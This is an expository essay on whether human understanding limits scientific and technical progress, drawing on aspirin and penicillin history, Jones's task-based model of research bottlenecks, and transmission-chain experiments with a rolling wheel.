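# Does human understanding limit scientific and technical progress? The evidence

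## The question and the main answers to it

Progress in science and technology depends on researchers' understanding, data, instruments and funding, and on how quickly they can test ideas. Philosophers, economic historians and anthropologists disagree about which of these limits progress, and in particular whether human understanding does.

Aspirin shows why they can disagree. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German firm Bayer, prepared pure acetylsalicylic acid in August 1897. Bayer's research director, Heinrich Dreser, tested it on animals and found that it lowered fever, dulled pain and reduced inflammation. He brought it to market in 1899, according to the review *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*. Nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it suppresses the body's production of prostaglandins, fatty compounds that play a part in inflammation. Another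 review, *Aspirin*, notes that households had used the drug for many years by then. *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond* recounts that aspirin had also served as the model for further anti-inflammatory drugs before Vane's result: phenylbutazone in the 1940s, the fenamates in the 1950s and indomethacin in the 1960s.

Hoffmann did understand the chemistry, however. Chemists had purified the active component of willow extract in 1828 and made salicylic acid from it in 1838, so he could deliberately alter one group on a molecule that they had studied for decades. But nobody understood the drug's effect on the body, which shows that a field may understand one part of a problem well and another not at all.

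### Terms

Understanding, as the word is used here, means being able to say why something works well enough to predict what happens when someone changes it. "Comprehension" means the same. Operational knowledge means knowing that a procedure works and how to carry it out, without knowing why. A pendulum clock makes the difference plain. For small swings the time of one full swing is approximately

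T ≈ 2π√(L/g),

where L is the length of the pendulum and g the strength of gravity. A clockmaker who has learned from his master how long to cut the rod has operational knowledge. One who has the formula, and knows where it comes from, can add that a rod four times as long will double the time of the swing, and that the clock will run slow on a high mountain, where gravity is weaker. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén, in *The Noetic Approach*, uses the same law as an example and points out that it also conveys what the swing does not depend on, such as the weight of the bob.

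An input is anything that research depends on, such as understanding, data, instruments, labour, money or time for tests. The limiting input, or bottleneck, is the one that would speed progress most if there were more of it, while more of the others would add little. It may well differ between fields, and within a field it may well change from one decade to the next.

It also matters who has the understanding. One engineer may understand a turbine, while a community may understand an airliner that none of its members understands alone, because the people who know the engines can question the people who know the wings. An explanation may also sit in an unread journal or inside a program without anyone understanding it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2003), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, defines what a society knows as everything its members know between them,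 and he holds that knowledge stored in books or drawings is meaningless unless it can pass to an actual person. Much then depends on how easily people can acquire the knowledge. Schrödinger's equations are very hard for the average citizen to learn but easy for an advanced physics student, and a society with such students can use them. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, require more of a community, whose members must be able to explain, defend and contest a claim and must pass that ability on. An archive of correct machine-made findings that no one can explain does not meet this requirement, whatever its size.

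A lack of understanding could hinder either finding a result or absorbing it, which means checking it, adopting it and building on it. People found aspirin without knowing how it worked, and they needed little such knowledge to adopt it, since patients could feel their fever fall. Mokyr observes that anyone can see that a laser printer beats a dot-matrix printer, but that with many medical and farming techniques, people need careful statistics or experiments to tell what works. Where results are hard to see, people are more willing to adopt a technique if they are confident in the knowledge behind it. Heidari and Mohseni describe a case in which finding outpaces absorbing because machines verify results faster than people can learn why they hold, so a growing share of results is verified but not understood.

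### What counts as progress

Philosophers have mostly meant one of four things by scientific progress. Alexander Bird sees it as accumulating knowledge, Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan as solving problems, and Karl Popper and Ilkka Niiniluoto as bringing theories closer to the truth. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, sees it as increasing understanding, so that science advances precisely when scientists grasp how to explain or predict more of the world correctly. There are also practical accounts, which measure progress by what people can do, including their control over nature.

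Dellsén's main argument against Bird is a case from 1905. Einstein showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, then small particles suspended in a liquid must jiggle visibly under a microscope. He wrote that he had too little precise information to judge whether this was the jiggling already known as Brownian motion, and many physicists still doubted the molecular theory. If knowledge requires good justification, he arguably knew neither that the theory was true nor that the phenomenon he had derived was real, yet he advanced physics. A defender of Bird might answer that Einstein gained conditional knowledge, that the theory would explain the motion if both were real. Dellsén replies that far too much would then count as progress. Nicole Oresme and other fourteenth-century scholars believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds, and a false theory explaining this would have given Oresme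 the same kind of conditional knowledge. Park (2017), in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?*, defends Bird against Dellsén's criticisms. He adds that understanding cannot account for progress if, as Dellsén allows, a scientist may understand by means of a theory that she accepts but does not believe.

Whoever is right, adopting Dellsén's definition would partly settle the present question before anyone looked at evidence. If progress is increased understanding, a field in which understanding stands still has stopped progressing, even if its drugs cure more diseases. The definition settles the question only partly because Dellsén sets a low bar for understanding. He grants some understanding of the weather to a person who can predict storms from a range of barometer readings, even if she cannot explain them. In the stricter sense used here, she has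 operational knowledge but not understanding, because she cannot say why the readings go with storms, and nothing she knows tells her that forcing the needle down will not bring rain. Similarly, an opaque forecasting program might give its users a little understanding in Dellsén's sense and none in the stricter one. Dellsén also sets technology aside because he thinks it typically promotes scientific progress without constituting it, so his account largely excludes the aspirin of 1899.

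Spescha (2026), in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, thinks that the definition of progress matters little, since all the accounts would agree on large contrasts, such as the natural sciences having lately advanced more than the social sciences. That seems right for ranking fields, but the definition matters here because the accounts disagree about cases where results improve without understanding, or understanding improves without results. Evidence can decide the question of practical and predictive success, which is whether treatments cure more people, machines run better and forecasts come true more often, and whether a lack of understanding slows any of this down.

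### Four answers

Mokyr argues that explanation widens the range of things people can invent. He divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge (statements about nature) and prescriptive knowledge (techniques, or instructions for making or doing something). Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, which he calls its epistemic base. That base can be no more than the knowledge that the technique works. Mokyr calls techniques of this kind, which people find by accident or by trial and error, singleton techniques. Other techniques cannot exist without a broader base. It is hard to imagine, for example, anyone discovering magnetic resonance imaging by accident, with no idea why it works.

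Mokyr's claim that every technique has a base is true almost by definition, because even a very narrow one counts, but his claims about the width of the base are more substantive. A wider base makes invention more likely because researchers waste less effort on things that cannot work. By the nineteenth century, for example, chemists knew enough to give up trying to turn base metals into gold, a search that had occupied Newton. A wider base also makes existing techniques easier to improve, because a person who knows why something works knows which parameters to adjust. With a fixed base, improvement brings diminishing returns and may eventually stop. Mokyr uses this to explain why the world before 1750, one of "iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science", produced path-breaking inventions but little sustained growth from them. On his reading, the Industrial Revolution was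 different because improvements continued after the first wave.

Mokyr qualifies this in several ways. Widening a technique's base eventually brings diminishing returns too, and a society may know a great deal that it never uses. The base need not be true. The theory of the four humours supported medical practice for centuries, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) gives a more successful example in early optics, which described refraction well from mistaken premises about vision. Mokyr also says that epistemic bases usually start narrow and often widen after an invention appears, sometimes because of it. This makes his theory hard to test, because finding wide bases alongside rapid improvement does not show which came first. He says patients need no biochemistry to use aspirin, but people who want to design a painkiller with fewer side effects may need it.

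The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd attribute progress mostly to trial, copying and selection. People imitate those who seem to do well. Imitation brings in small changes, some deliberate and many accidental, and the helpful ones spread because their users attract more imitators. Over generations a bow, a boat or a way of preparing a poisonous root can become better than any of its users could have designed or can explain. Progress would then depend mostly on how many people try things and how well they learn from one another. Researchers have tested this with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant inherits the previous participant's solution and tries to improve it. Spescha points out that a trial can be an elaborate theory, and that trials are blind only beyond the limits of existing knowledge. Mokyr could therefore agree with the anthropologists that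 trial and error goes on everywhere, while disagreeing with them about how much an explanation shortens it.

A different view is that new instruments and methods set the pace of progress. Alexander Krauss, who has collected data on major discoveries, defends a strong form of it. Mokyr himself supplies much of the history in his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), where he describes as an empirical regularity that new tools often drove waves of scientific advance. Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope lens of 1830 removed the colour fringes and blur of earlier instruments, so biologists could see cells and bacteria clearly. X-ray crystallography, which reveals the arrangement of atoms in a crystal, has led to more than twenty Nobel Prizes. But Mokyr thinks the influence runs both ways, with scientific understanding also leading to new technology. Otto von Guericke's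 vacuum pump was part of the study of atmospheric pressure that Torricelli had begun in 1643, and that study led to the steam engine. Anyone who thinks instruments are the limiting input must also claim that explanations follow readily enough once the right instrument exists.

The remaining answer is that progress depends most on how quickly and accurately people can test what they try. Spescha argues that fields advance fastest where tests are quick, cheap, accurate and easy to run in parallel, and that researchers in slow fields are not to blame. He cares less about where a trial came from than about whether people can test it rigorously and repeatedly. On this view, Bayer's great advantage in the 1890s was that people can tell within hours whether a fever drug works.

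### Control ahead of understanding

Artificial intelligence has made the question more pressing. In *After science*, a 2025 article in *Science*, James Evans and Eamon Duede claim that the human ability to control nature "is beginning to outpace human understanding of nature", and that control sometimes seems possible with no understanding at all. Fluid flow illustrates their claim. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* describes programs that learn from very large sets of examples to predict how a fluid will move. These programs are often more accurate than conventional numerical methods, yet they contain no explicit representation of the mechanics.

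Control and understanding have no common unit, so it is hard to say how far one has outpaced the other. Evans and Duede call the change an inversion, and for modern science it may be one. But if Mokyr is right about farmers and ironmakers before 1750, control without much understanding was normal in technology for most of history. His theory predicts that such control can improve only up to a limit. Fast testing by machines might remove that limit or only raise it. The four answers imply different forecasts on this point, so the present is a better test of them than most of the past.

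Curiosity used to drive people to seek understanding, and control often came with it. Evans and Duede also fear that if people can gain control without understanding, fewer will feel the curiosity that leads to new questions. Aspirin had sold well for seventy-two years before Vane explained how it worked, and nobody had needed the explanation to sell it. Heidari and Mohseni worry instead that a society that cannot explain what it relies on may not notice errors and so may not correct them.

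## How to identify the limiting input

The four answers all rest on a claim about what happens to progress when one input improves and the others stay the same. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones puts such claims into a mathematical model, which can be used to calculate how much an input could hold progress back. To find out which input did so in a given field and decade, historians need tests they can apply to the historical record, and all of these tests can mislead.

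### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research as a set of tasks, such as framing a question, collecting data, building a prototype and testing it. The speed of progress depends on how much researchers accomplish at each:

Ż = ζ Z^φ [ ∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, for example the efficiency of a solar cell or the survival of heart patients, and Ż is the speed at which it improves. Each task j is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and r(j) is the output at that task. The constant ζ sets the scale. The exponent φ (phi) reflects whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder. The part in brackets is a kind of average of the outputs at all the tasks, and θ (theta) determines which kind.

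Suppose a project has two tasks of equal weight, each with an output of 1, and one improves a hundredfold. With θ = 1, the bracket is an ordinary average and rises to 50.5. With θ = 0, it is a geometric average, the square root of 1 × 100, and rises to 10. With θ = −1, it is a harmonic average, the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. It then rises only to 1.98, and further improvement in the same task cannot raise it above 2.

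The reciprocal of a step's output is the time that step takes per sample. If two steps each process one sample an hour, a hundredfold improvement in the second cuts its time to 36 seconds, but every sample still spends an hour in the first. Jones points out that the same rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, governs how much faster a computer runs when engineers improve some of its parts.

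θ measures how far high output in one task can make up for low output in another. When θ is below zero, even unlimited improvement in some tasks brings only a limited gain, and the tasks that have not improved, called bottlenecks, set the limit. When θ is zero or below, a project that gets nothing from one of its tasks makes no progress.

In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. A laboratory with a fixed budget spends its money wherever it speeds progress most. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in official figures for the United States and other rich countries, so Jones usually assigns the remaining third to machines. He notes, however, that much of that third pays for buildings and materials.

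If the machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, then with θ = −1 the rate of progress rises to (2/3)^−2, or 2.25 times what it was. This is 1.5 squared because the laboratory gains in two ways. The machine tasks no longer cause any delay, which speeds the work by a factor of 1.5. The third of the budget that used to pay for them can also hire more people for the remaining tasks, which speeds the work by another factor of 1.5. A laboratory that cannot find anyone suitable to hire gets only the first gain.

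Most of the improvement comes from the first tenfold increase in the machines' productivity. By the same formula, machines that are ten times as productive multiply the rate of progress by 1.68, and machines that are a hundred times as productive multiply it by 2.04. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, while telescopes and particle accelerators stay as they are, even infinitely productive AI multiplies the rate by only 1.44.

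Machines have a much larger effect if they take over more of the work. With θ = −1, the ceiling is one divided by the square of the share of original spending that went to the tasks people still do. If infinitely productive machines also take over 25% of the tasks that people do now, that share is a half and the ceiling rises to 4 times. If they take over 90%, the share is one fifteenth and the ceiling rises to 225 times. For a tenfold acceleration, machines would have to take over about half of what researchers do now, however productive the machines were.

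These figures describe the immediate effect at a fixed budget and fixed prices. The later effect depends on φ. Jones cites evidence that each proportional improvement is harder to get than the last, both in the economy as a whole and in computer chips, so some of the initial acceleration would fade.

### Understanding as one of the tasks

This calculation extends Jones's model to understanding, which he does not treat as a separate input. Suppose some research tasks require a person who can explain why something works, and infinitely productive machines take over the rest. Let u be the share of spending that went to the tasks that still need a person, measured before the machines took over. The ceiling is then 1/u raised to the power (1 − θ)/(−θ), or 1/u² when θ = −1.

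| Share of spending on tasks that need understanding | Ceiling at θ = −1/2 | Ceiling at θ = −1 | Ceiling at θ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| 20% | 125 times | 25 times | 8.5 times |
| 10% | 1,000 times | 100 times | 22 times |
| 5% | 8,000 times | 400 times | 54 times |

Two people can therefore agree that understanding is a bottleneck and still expect very different speedups in progress. With θ = −1, someone who thinks half of research needs understanding should expect progress to become at most four times faster, while someone who thinks a twentieth of research needs it can expect up to four hundred times.

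Understanding's share is hard to measure in practice because laboratories don't list it separately in their accounts, and a chemist who works out why a reaction failed is usually also deciding what to try next. Money cannot always buy more understanding, either. If a laboratory cannot find anyone who understands the problem better, it cannot use money saved on other inputs to get more understanding, and the ceiling at θ = −1 drops from 1/u² to 1/u.

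A more serious difficulty is that, under the model, a field with no output at one of its tasks should make no progress, yet Bayer developed aspirin without knowing what it did in the body. This advance therefore did not depend on that kind of understanding, so its share was zero. The model can only show what follows if a field needs a given piece of understanding, not whether the field needs it.

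Mokyr's account suggests a different role for understanding in the equation. If an explanation mainly helps people choose which experiments to run, it raises the productivity of other tasks rather than being a task itself. Without it, researchers would need more trials for each success, but this wouldn't cap progress, and sufficiently fast and cheap testing could make up the difference. Much of the disagreement between Mokyr and those who stress testing is about which of these two roles understanding plays.

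The size of any ceiling also depends on θ. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it in a 2019 study of how the success of teams of scientists and inventors varies with their members' records. As Jones reports, they analysed hundreds of fields separately and found θ below zero in all of them, with a value of about −1 in the median field. This means a weak member pulls a team down more than an equally exceptional strong member lifts it. But the study compares only people. It can show how far a brilliant statistician makes up for a mediocre biologist, but a better microscope may not make up for a missing theory to the same extent. Jones acknowledges that the study does not vary machines, and replies that the same analytic principles apply. The method does carry over to machines, but that is no reason to expect the same value of θ.

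Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studies a machine input, computing power. It estimates how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff towards computing power between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which corresponds to a θ of about +0.6 and means no bottleneck. When they instead counted how many experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero. That would make θ very strongly negative, so extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

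They had only 27 observations, and without better data they assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. They interpret the results with caution, which is warranted because a reasonable change in what they count reverses the answer. Without a good estimate from AI research, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* cites one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7 (θ ≈ −0.4).

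Some economists do not start from a negative θ. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing, and they multiply the productivities of the four stages, which works much like θ = 0. If any stage's productivity is zero, the total is zero. Otherwise, doubling the productivity of any stage doubles the total, however low the others are. They also write of bottlenecks, but in their formula, unlike in Jones's, a large enough gain in design can make up for slow testing. They assume, rather than derive, that human judgment, in which they include the ability to form hypotheses about causes, will be indispensable for roughly the next ten years.

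None of these estimates concerns understanding as against instruments, data or tests. For that, the evidence has to come largely from history.

### Five tests for a historical case

The simplest test is whether the explanation came before or after the advance. An advance that came first cannot have depended on the explanation. This is the firmest conclusion any test allows, but it is narrow, because people nearly always have some partial understanding. Aspirin, for example, cannot have depended on Vane's explanation, but it may have depended on Hoffmann's chemistry. A historian therefore has to specify which explanation is at issue and who had it. Otherwise, each side can support its view by choosing the part of the problem that suits it. If the explanation came first, the test shows much less, because the explanation may have led to the advance or the inventors may never have heard of it.

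A second approach is to measure the lag between the arrival of the necessary instruments and data and the discovery or explanation itself. A short lag suggests that people had been waiting for the instrument, and Krauss relies on this reasoning in his work on major discoveries. A long lag suggests that they were waiting for something else, perhaps an idea. The result depends on where one starts counting. Galileo saw Neptune through his telescope in December 1612 and took it for a star. Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest identified it as a planet in Berlin in September 1846, on the first night they looked, because Urbain Le Verrier had calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. If a telescope was the only equipment needed, the lag was more than 230 years, and the missing input was the theory of gravity. But Le Verrier also needed data on Uranus, which William Herschel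 discovered only in 1781, and it took decades of measurements to show that the planet was straying from its predicted orbit. Alexis Bouvard published tables of that orbit in 1821, and Uranus soon departed from them. Counted from 1821, the lag is 25 years.

Hindsight makes lags look longer than they were. Observers at Jérôme Lalande's observatory in Paris recorded Neptune on two nights in May 1795, but they thought it was a star and attributed the slight difference between its two positions to error. Observers often made errors, and an astronomer who pursued every discrepancy of that size would have had little time for anything else. The discovery is easy to see in their notes only if you know about Neptune. When we say that people "already had the data", we may mean only that the relevant data are easy to pick out now.

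The test closest to the definition of a limiting input is relaxation, which means checking what happened after one input suddenly grew. Jones uses it as a rough guide to θ. His computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that pace, so other tasks must be holding it back. If progress had sped up sharply, computation would probably have been the limit.

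Inputs rarely grow one at a time. A war or a rich patron may bring money, staff and equipment at the same time, and nobody can then tell which of them mattered. A weak response to a new tool is also hard to interpret, because researchers may take years to reorganise their work around it. Once researchers overcome one limit, another takes its place, so increasing the limiting input may speed up progress only briefly. Someone who looks at the average rate of progress a decade later may miss the effect.

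Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing two similar fields, or two countries working on the same thing, that differ in one input. Spescha makes this kind of comparison between fields with quick tests and fields with slow ones. Such fields usually differ in other ways too, so the comparison is not conclusive. Physicists can test their ideas faster than sociologists, but they also have more exact theories, more money for equipment, and objects of study that do not change their behaviour in response to published results. One advantage also tends to bring others, since a field with good theories attracts money for instruments.

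The last test is to look for unused pieces, meaning published facts that nobody had connected. Where these existed, that step required someone to read the right papers and see what they meant together, not more data or better instruments, so the limit was in absorbing or understanding. Hindsight can mislead here too, because any large library also holds many false findings and countless pairs of findings that lead nowhere when combined. Researchers may also have noticed the connection but lacked the money or motive to pursue it.

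All five tests can fail at once if someone applies them only to successes. A historian who collects unexplained drugs that worked will find plenty, but will miss the much larger number of unexplained substances that doctors tried and gave up. Collecting theories that led to inventions has the same flaw. A fair comparison of the two routes would require each one's success rate, and most of the failures left no record.

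### Penicillin

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, found mould growing in a dish of staphylococci, bacteria that infect wounds. The colonies near the mould had dissolved. He grew the mould in broth and found that the liquid, which he named penicillin, stopped several kinds of dangerous bacteria from growing and did not harm animals. He published this in 1929 and suggested that penicillin might serve as an antiseptic, but he used it mostly to keep unwanted bacteria out of his cultures. His assistants could not concentrate it in a stable form. The biochemist Harold Raistrick and his colleagues got further. They reported in 1932 that penicillin would pass from acidified broth into ether, but they lost it when they evaporated the ether.

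Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem of purifying penicillin at Oxford in the late 1930s. Their colleague Norman Heatley shook the ether containing the penicillin with slightly alkaline water instead of evaporating it. The penicillin passed back into the water, which the team then removed by freeze-drying. On 25 May 1940 they gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning the untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive. In February 1941 the team treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved for several days, until the penicillin ran out, and he died in March.

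That summer Florey and Heatley took the work to the United States. At a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer fed the mould on corn steep liquor, a by-product of starch making, and raised the penicillin yield about tenfold. The laboratory found a more productive strain on a mouldy cantaloupe in 1943, and researchers elsewhere improved it by irradiating it and keeping the best mutants. Manufacturers also learned to grow the mould in deep tanks with air pumped through them, instead of on the surface of shallow vessels. Pfizer opened a large deep-tank plant in Brooklyn in March 1944. According to the American Chemical Society, American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945.

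Mass production of penicillin cannot have been limited by ignorance of the drug's structure or of how it kills bacteria, because it began before either was known. Factories were already making penicillin in bulk when Dorothy Hodgkin established its structure in 1945, and only in the 1950s and 1960s did biochemists work out that it kills growing bacteria by preventing them from building their walls properly. But chemists had long understood why weak acids such as penicillin move from acidified water into ether and return to water as salts, which is the behavior Heatley's method relies on. Moyer's use of corn steep liquor depended less on such understanding. The liquor worked partly because it contains a building block of the penicillin molecule, whose structure nobody yet knew.

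Nearly twelve years passed between Fleming's observation and the experiment on mice, and missing equipment explains little of that lag. Bacteriologists had been testing drugs on infected mice since before the First World War. Every chemistry laboratory had ether and acids, and freeze-drying was available by the mid-1930s. Fleming could reasonably expect penicillin to fail inside the body, because in his laboratory's tests it took hours to kill bacteria but disappeared from a rabbit's blood within about half an hour. He was wrong, and his mistake may have added years to the delay. A better understanding of how drugs act in the body might have prevented the mistake. If the crude broth was strong enough, an experiment on a few mice might also have prevented it, without requiring any theory.

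The relaxation test applies at more than one point. In 1935 Gerhard Domagk of Bayer published evidence that Prontosil, a red dye, cured streptococcal infections in mice. He could not explain why, and the dye did nothing to the same bacteria in a test tube. Many doctors had doubted that any drug could cure common bacterial infections throughout the body, but Prontosil did. Work on penicillin revived within a few years, as one would expect if researchers had lacked a reason to try. The connection is uncertain, because Florey later said that he and Chain had started out of scientific interest, without thinking of patients.

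The wartime expansion is a clearer case. Penicillin output grew almost eightyfold in a year without any new explanation of how the drug worked. Money, better strains and deep tanks arrived together, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. But the British and American governments also had hundreds of chemists investigate penicillin's structure and try to synthesise it, so that manufacturers could do without the mould. The chemists learned a great deal about the molecule and still had no practical way to make it when the war ended. So a large increase in understanding did little for supply in those years, while improvements in fermentation did a great deal.

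A comparison with Germany supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. German chemists had an outstanding record in drugs and could read Fleming's paper and the first reports from Oxford. They knew as little as the Americans about how penicillin killed bacteria, yet they produced very little of it during the war. Differences in fermentation skill and resources could explain this, but so could other differences. German doctors already had Prontosil and its successors, Allied governments kept production methods secret, and bombing damaged German industry.

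Many of the unused pieces were in print by 1932. Chain came across Fleming's paper in 1938, nine years after it was published, while reading about substances that attack bacteria, but several people had read it before him. Raistrick worked with Fleming's own strain of mould. Cecil Paine, a doctor in Sheffield who had studied at St Mary's, cured eye infections with crude penicillin in 1930 and never published the results. These early readers had little reason to persist with such an unstable substance, and none of them had a team like Florey's that combined chemistry with animal experiments.

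Together, the tests support a fairly definite conclusion that ignorance of how penicillin kills bacteria did not limit its development before 1945. The limit in the 1930s was probably effort, because too few people with the right combination of skills worked on it and nobody tried it on infected mice. From 1940 the limit was supply, at first because the Oxford team was small and poorly equipped and then because the mould yielded so little. It is less certain how much Fleming's mistaken expectation contributed to the delay, or how long mass production would have taken in peacetime. The conclusion holds only for the years before 1945. Chemists needed to know penicillin's structure in the late 1950s, when they learned to isolate the core of the molecule and attach new side chains to it. Some of the resulting drugs killed bacteria that had become resistant to the original.

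Penicillin was also unusually safe to use without understanding how it worked. Human cells have no wall of the kind it attacks, so even impure doses did most patients little harm. Gramicidin, which René Dubos isolated from a soil bacterium in 1939, also killed dangerous bacteria, but it destroyed red blood cells in the bloodstream, so doctors could use it only on the surface of the body. In 1929 Fleming had no theory from which he could have predicted whether his mould's product would be safe inside the body, and he could find out only by trying it.

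## Experiments on improving a device without understanding it

In a laboratory, researchers can decide what each participant knows and record every failed attempt. They cannot do this with historical cases, because nobody can rerun the 1930s with one input changed and most failed drugs left no record. Their main method is the transmission chain, in which people take over and improve one another's solutions. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes how Caldwell and Millen had participants build paper aeroplanes and towers of spaghetti and modelling clay in such chains. Later planes flew farther and later towers were taller, although a different person made each one and nobody had more time than the first. However, most people know something about folding paper and stacking things, so these tasks could not show how much understanding the improvement required.

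### The wheel

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment with a less familiar device, a wheel that rolls down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel has four spokes, each with a weight that can sit at any of 12 distances from the axle, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements.

Two quantities determine how fast the wheel goes. One is the moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to make the wheel spin faster, which is smallest when all the weights are close to the axle. The other is the position of the centre of mass. If the top and right-hand weights are farther out than the other two, the centre of mass starts above the axle and towards the downhill side, and its fall helps turn the wheel. But moving a weight outwards also raises the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheels are a compromise between a low moment of inertia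 and a well-placed centre of mass.

The 140 participants came from universities in Lille. Half of them worked from results alone, in 14 chains of five. Each person had five tries and could see the last two arrangements the previous person had tested, with their speeds. Their pay depended on their own wheels and on the next person's. On the last try, the first person's wheel averaged 123.6 metres an hour across the chains (about 29 seconds for the descent), and the fifth person's averaged 145.7 (about 25 seconds). The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres an hour, so the chains achieved about seven tenths of the improvement that was possible after the first person's turn.

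After their five tries, participants predicted which wheel would arrive first in each of ten pairs. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. The average score was 4.60 out of ten in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. The wheels had improved without any improvement in participants' understanding, as Boyd and Henrich's theory predicts.

### How inherited theories narrow the search

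The other 70 participants could also write a theory of up to 340 characters for their successor. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and their understanding again hardly changed, apart from slightly higher scores in the last generation. Most of the theories were poor. Of the 56 people who inherited one, six received a theory that covered both quantities, 15 received one about inertia alone, 17 received one about the centre of mass alone, and 18 received one that mentioned neither.

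The theories did affect what people tried. Those who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than others on the questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass. Those who had read about the centre of mass did the reverse. People who had inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels, or only unbalanced ones, had the same lopsided scores. The theories therefore probably worked by steering people towards certain wheels, since someone who never builds an unbalanced wheel never sees what it does. Because only two quantities mattered, what people gained on one made up for what they lost on the other, but if twenty had mattered, they would have lost more than they gained by learning about one and overlooking the rest.

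In these chains, a weak predecessor might pass on both a bad theory and bad wheels, so their effects are hard to separate. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues avoided this problem in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (2025) by randomly giving 200 people either no theory or one of four. One theory covered both inertia and the centre of mass, one covered only inertia, and one covered only the centre of mass. The fourth, misleading theory recommended keeping the horizontal weights closer to the axle than the vertical ones.

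People who received a theory experimented as much as those who did not. In every group, people built nearly five different wheels in five tries, but the kinds of wheel differed between groups. Those given the inertia theory or the misleading theory built about three balanced wheels and fewer than two unbalanced ones. People in the other two groups built about one balanced wheel and nearly four unbalanced ones. Afterwards, 30% of those given the misleading theory offered it as their own explanation, even though they had watched their wheels run. Nobody in the group without a theory came up with it.

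Derex and colleagues compare this with the development of early jet engines. Engineers attached the turbine blades to their disc so close to the hot part of the blade that the disc overheated, and they had to make the disc from a heavy, expensive steel. Almost a decade passed before anyone solved the problem by moving the attachment point farther from the hot part.

However, people who received the full theory or the inertia theory later built faster wheels than people who received no theory. None of the 40 people without a theory worked out the full one, while 45% of those who had received it could state it at the end. This partly supports Mokyr's view that knowledge about a technique makes it easier to improve. People who received the full theory learned to keep every weight close to the axle except the top one, but they weren't told why, so what they received was closer to operational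 knowledge than to understanding. The full theory also helped no more than the inertia theory alone.

### Whether understanding stayed the same

Understanding may have helped people improve the wheel even though their test scores stayed flat. A translator may know no more French after translating a book than before, but still needed French to translate it. Olivier Morin, a cognitive scientist who took no part in the wheel study, made a similar objection in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. He said that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random".

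The results from Lille support him. Even without a theory, people mostly put the centre of mass either on the axle or up and to the right, where it helps. Derex and his co-authors acknowledged that these intuitions must have sped up the improvement. A less careful press release from the French research agency CNRS, *It is not necessary to understand a technology in order to improve it!*, describes the arrangements people tried as "more or less random".

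François Osiurak and his team in Lyon doubted that understanding had stayed the same. The test in Lille allowed a third answer, "no difference", which was always wrong. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team suspected that participants had expected all three answers to be correct about equally often, and had therefore wasted about a third of their choices. The third option also makes a score of 4.6 hard to interpret, because someone who guessed evenly among the three answers would average 3.3, while someone who guessed only between the two wheels would average 5.

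In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without this option, and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two also rose together when people could pass on only partial or degraded information. The solutions in different chains tended to become more alike, which the team attributes to people reasoning their way to similar designs.

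A third group repeated the wheel task in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). They tested participants on the ten pairs from Lille, without the "no difference" answer, and also graded the theories that participants wrote. Wheel speed was related to the quality of the theories, which rose over the first four generations, but not to test scores. They conclude that the test is a poor measure of understanding, because people practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them.

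Högberg and colleagues may be right about the test, but their own measure also has a weakness. Each participant read the previous person's theory before writing one, so some of the improvement could come from copying. They also kept comparing their results with those of the earlier experiments in Lille and Lyon as they recruited, and stopped when additional participants no longer changed the comparison. This makes the agreement between the experiments less convincing.

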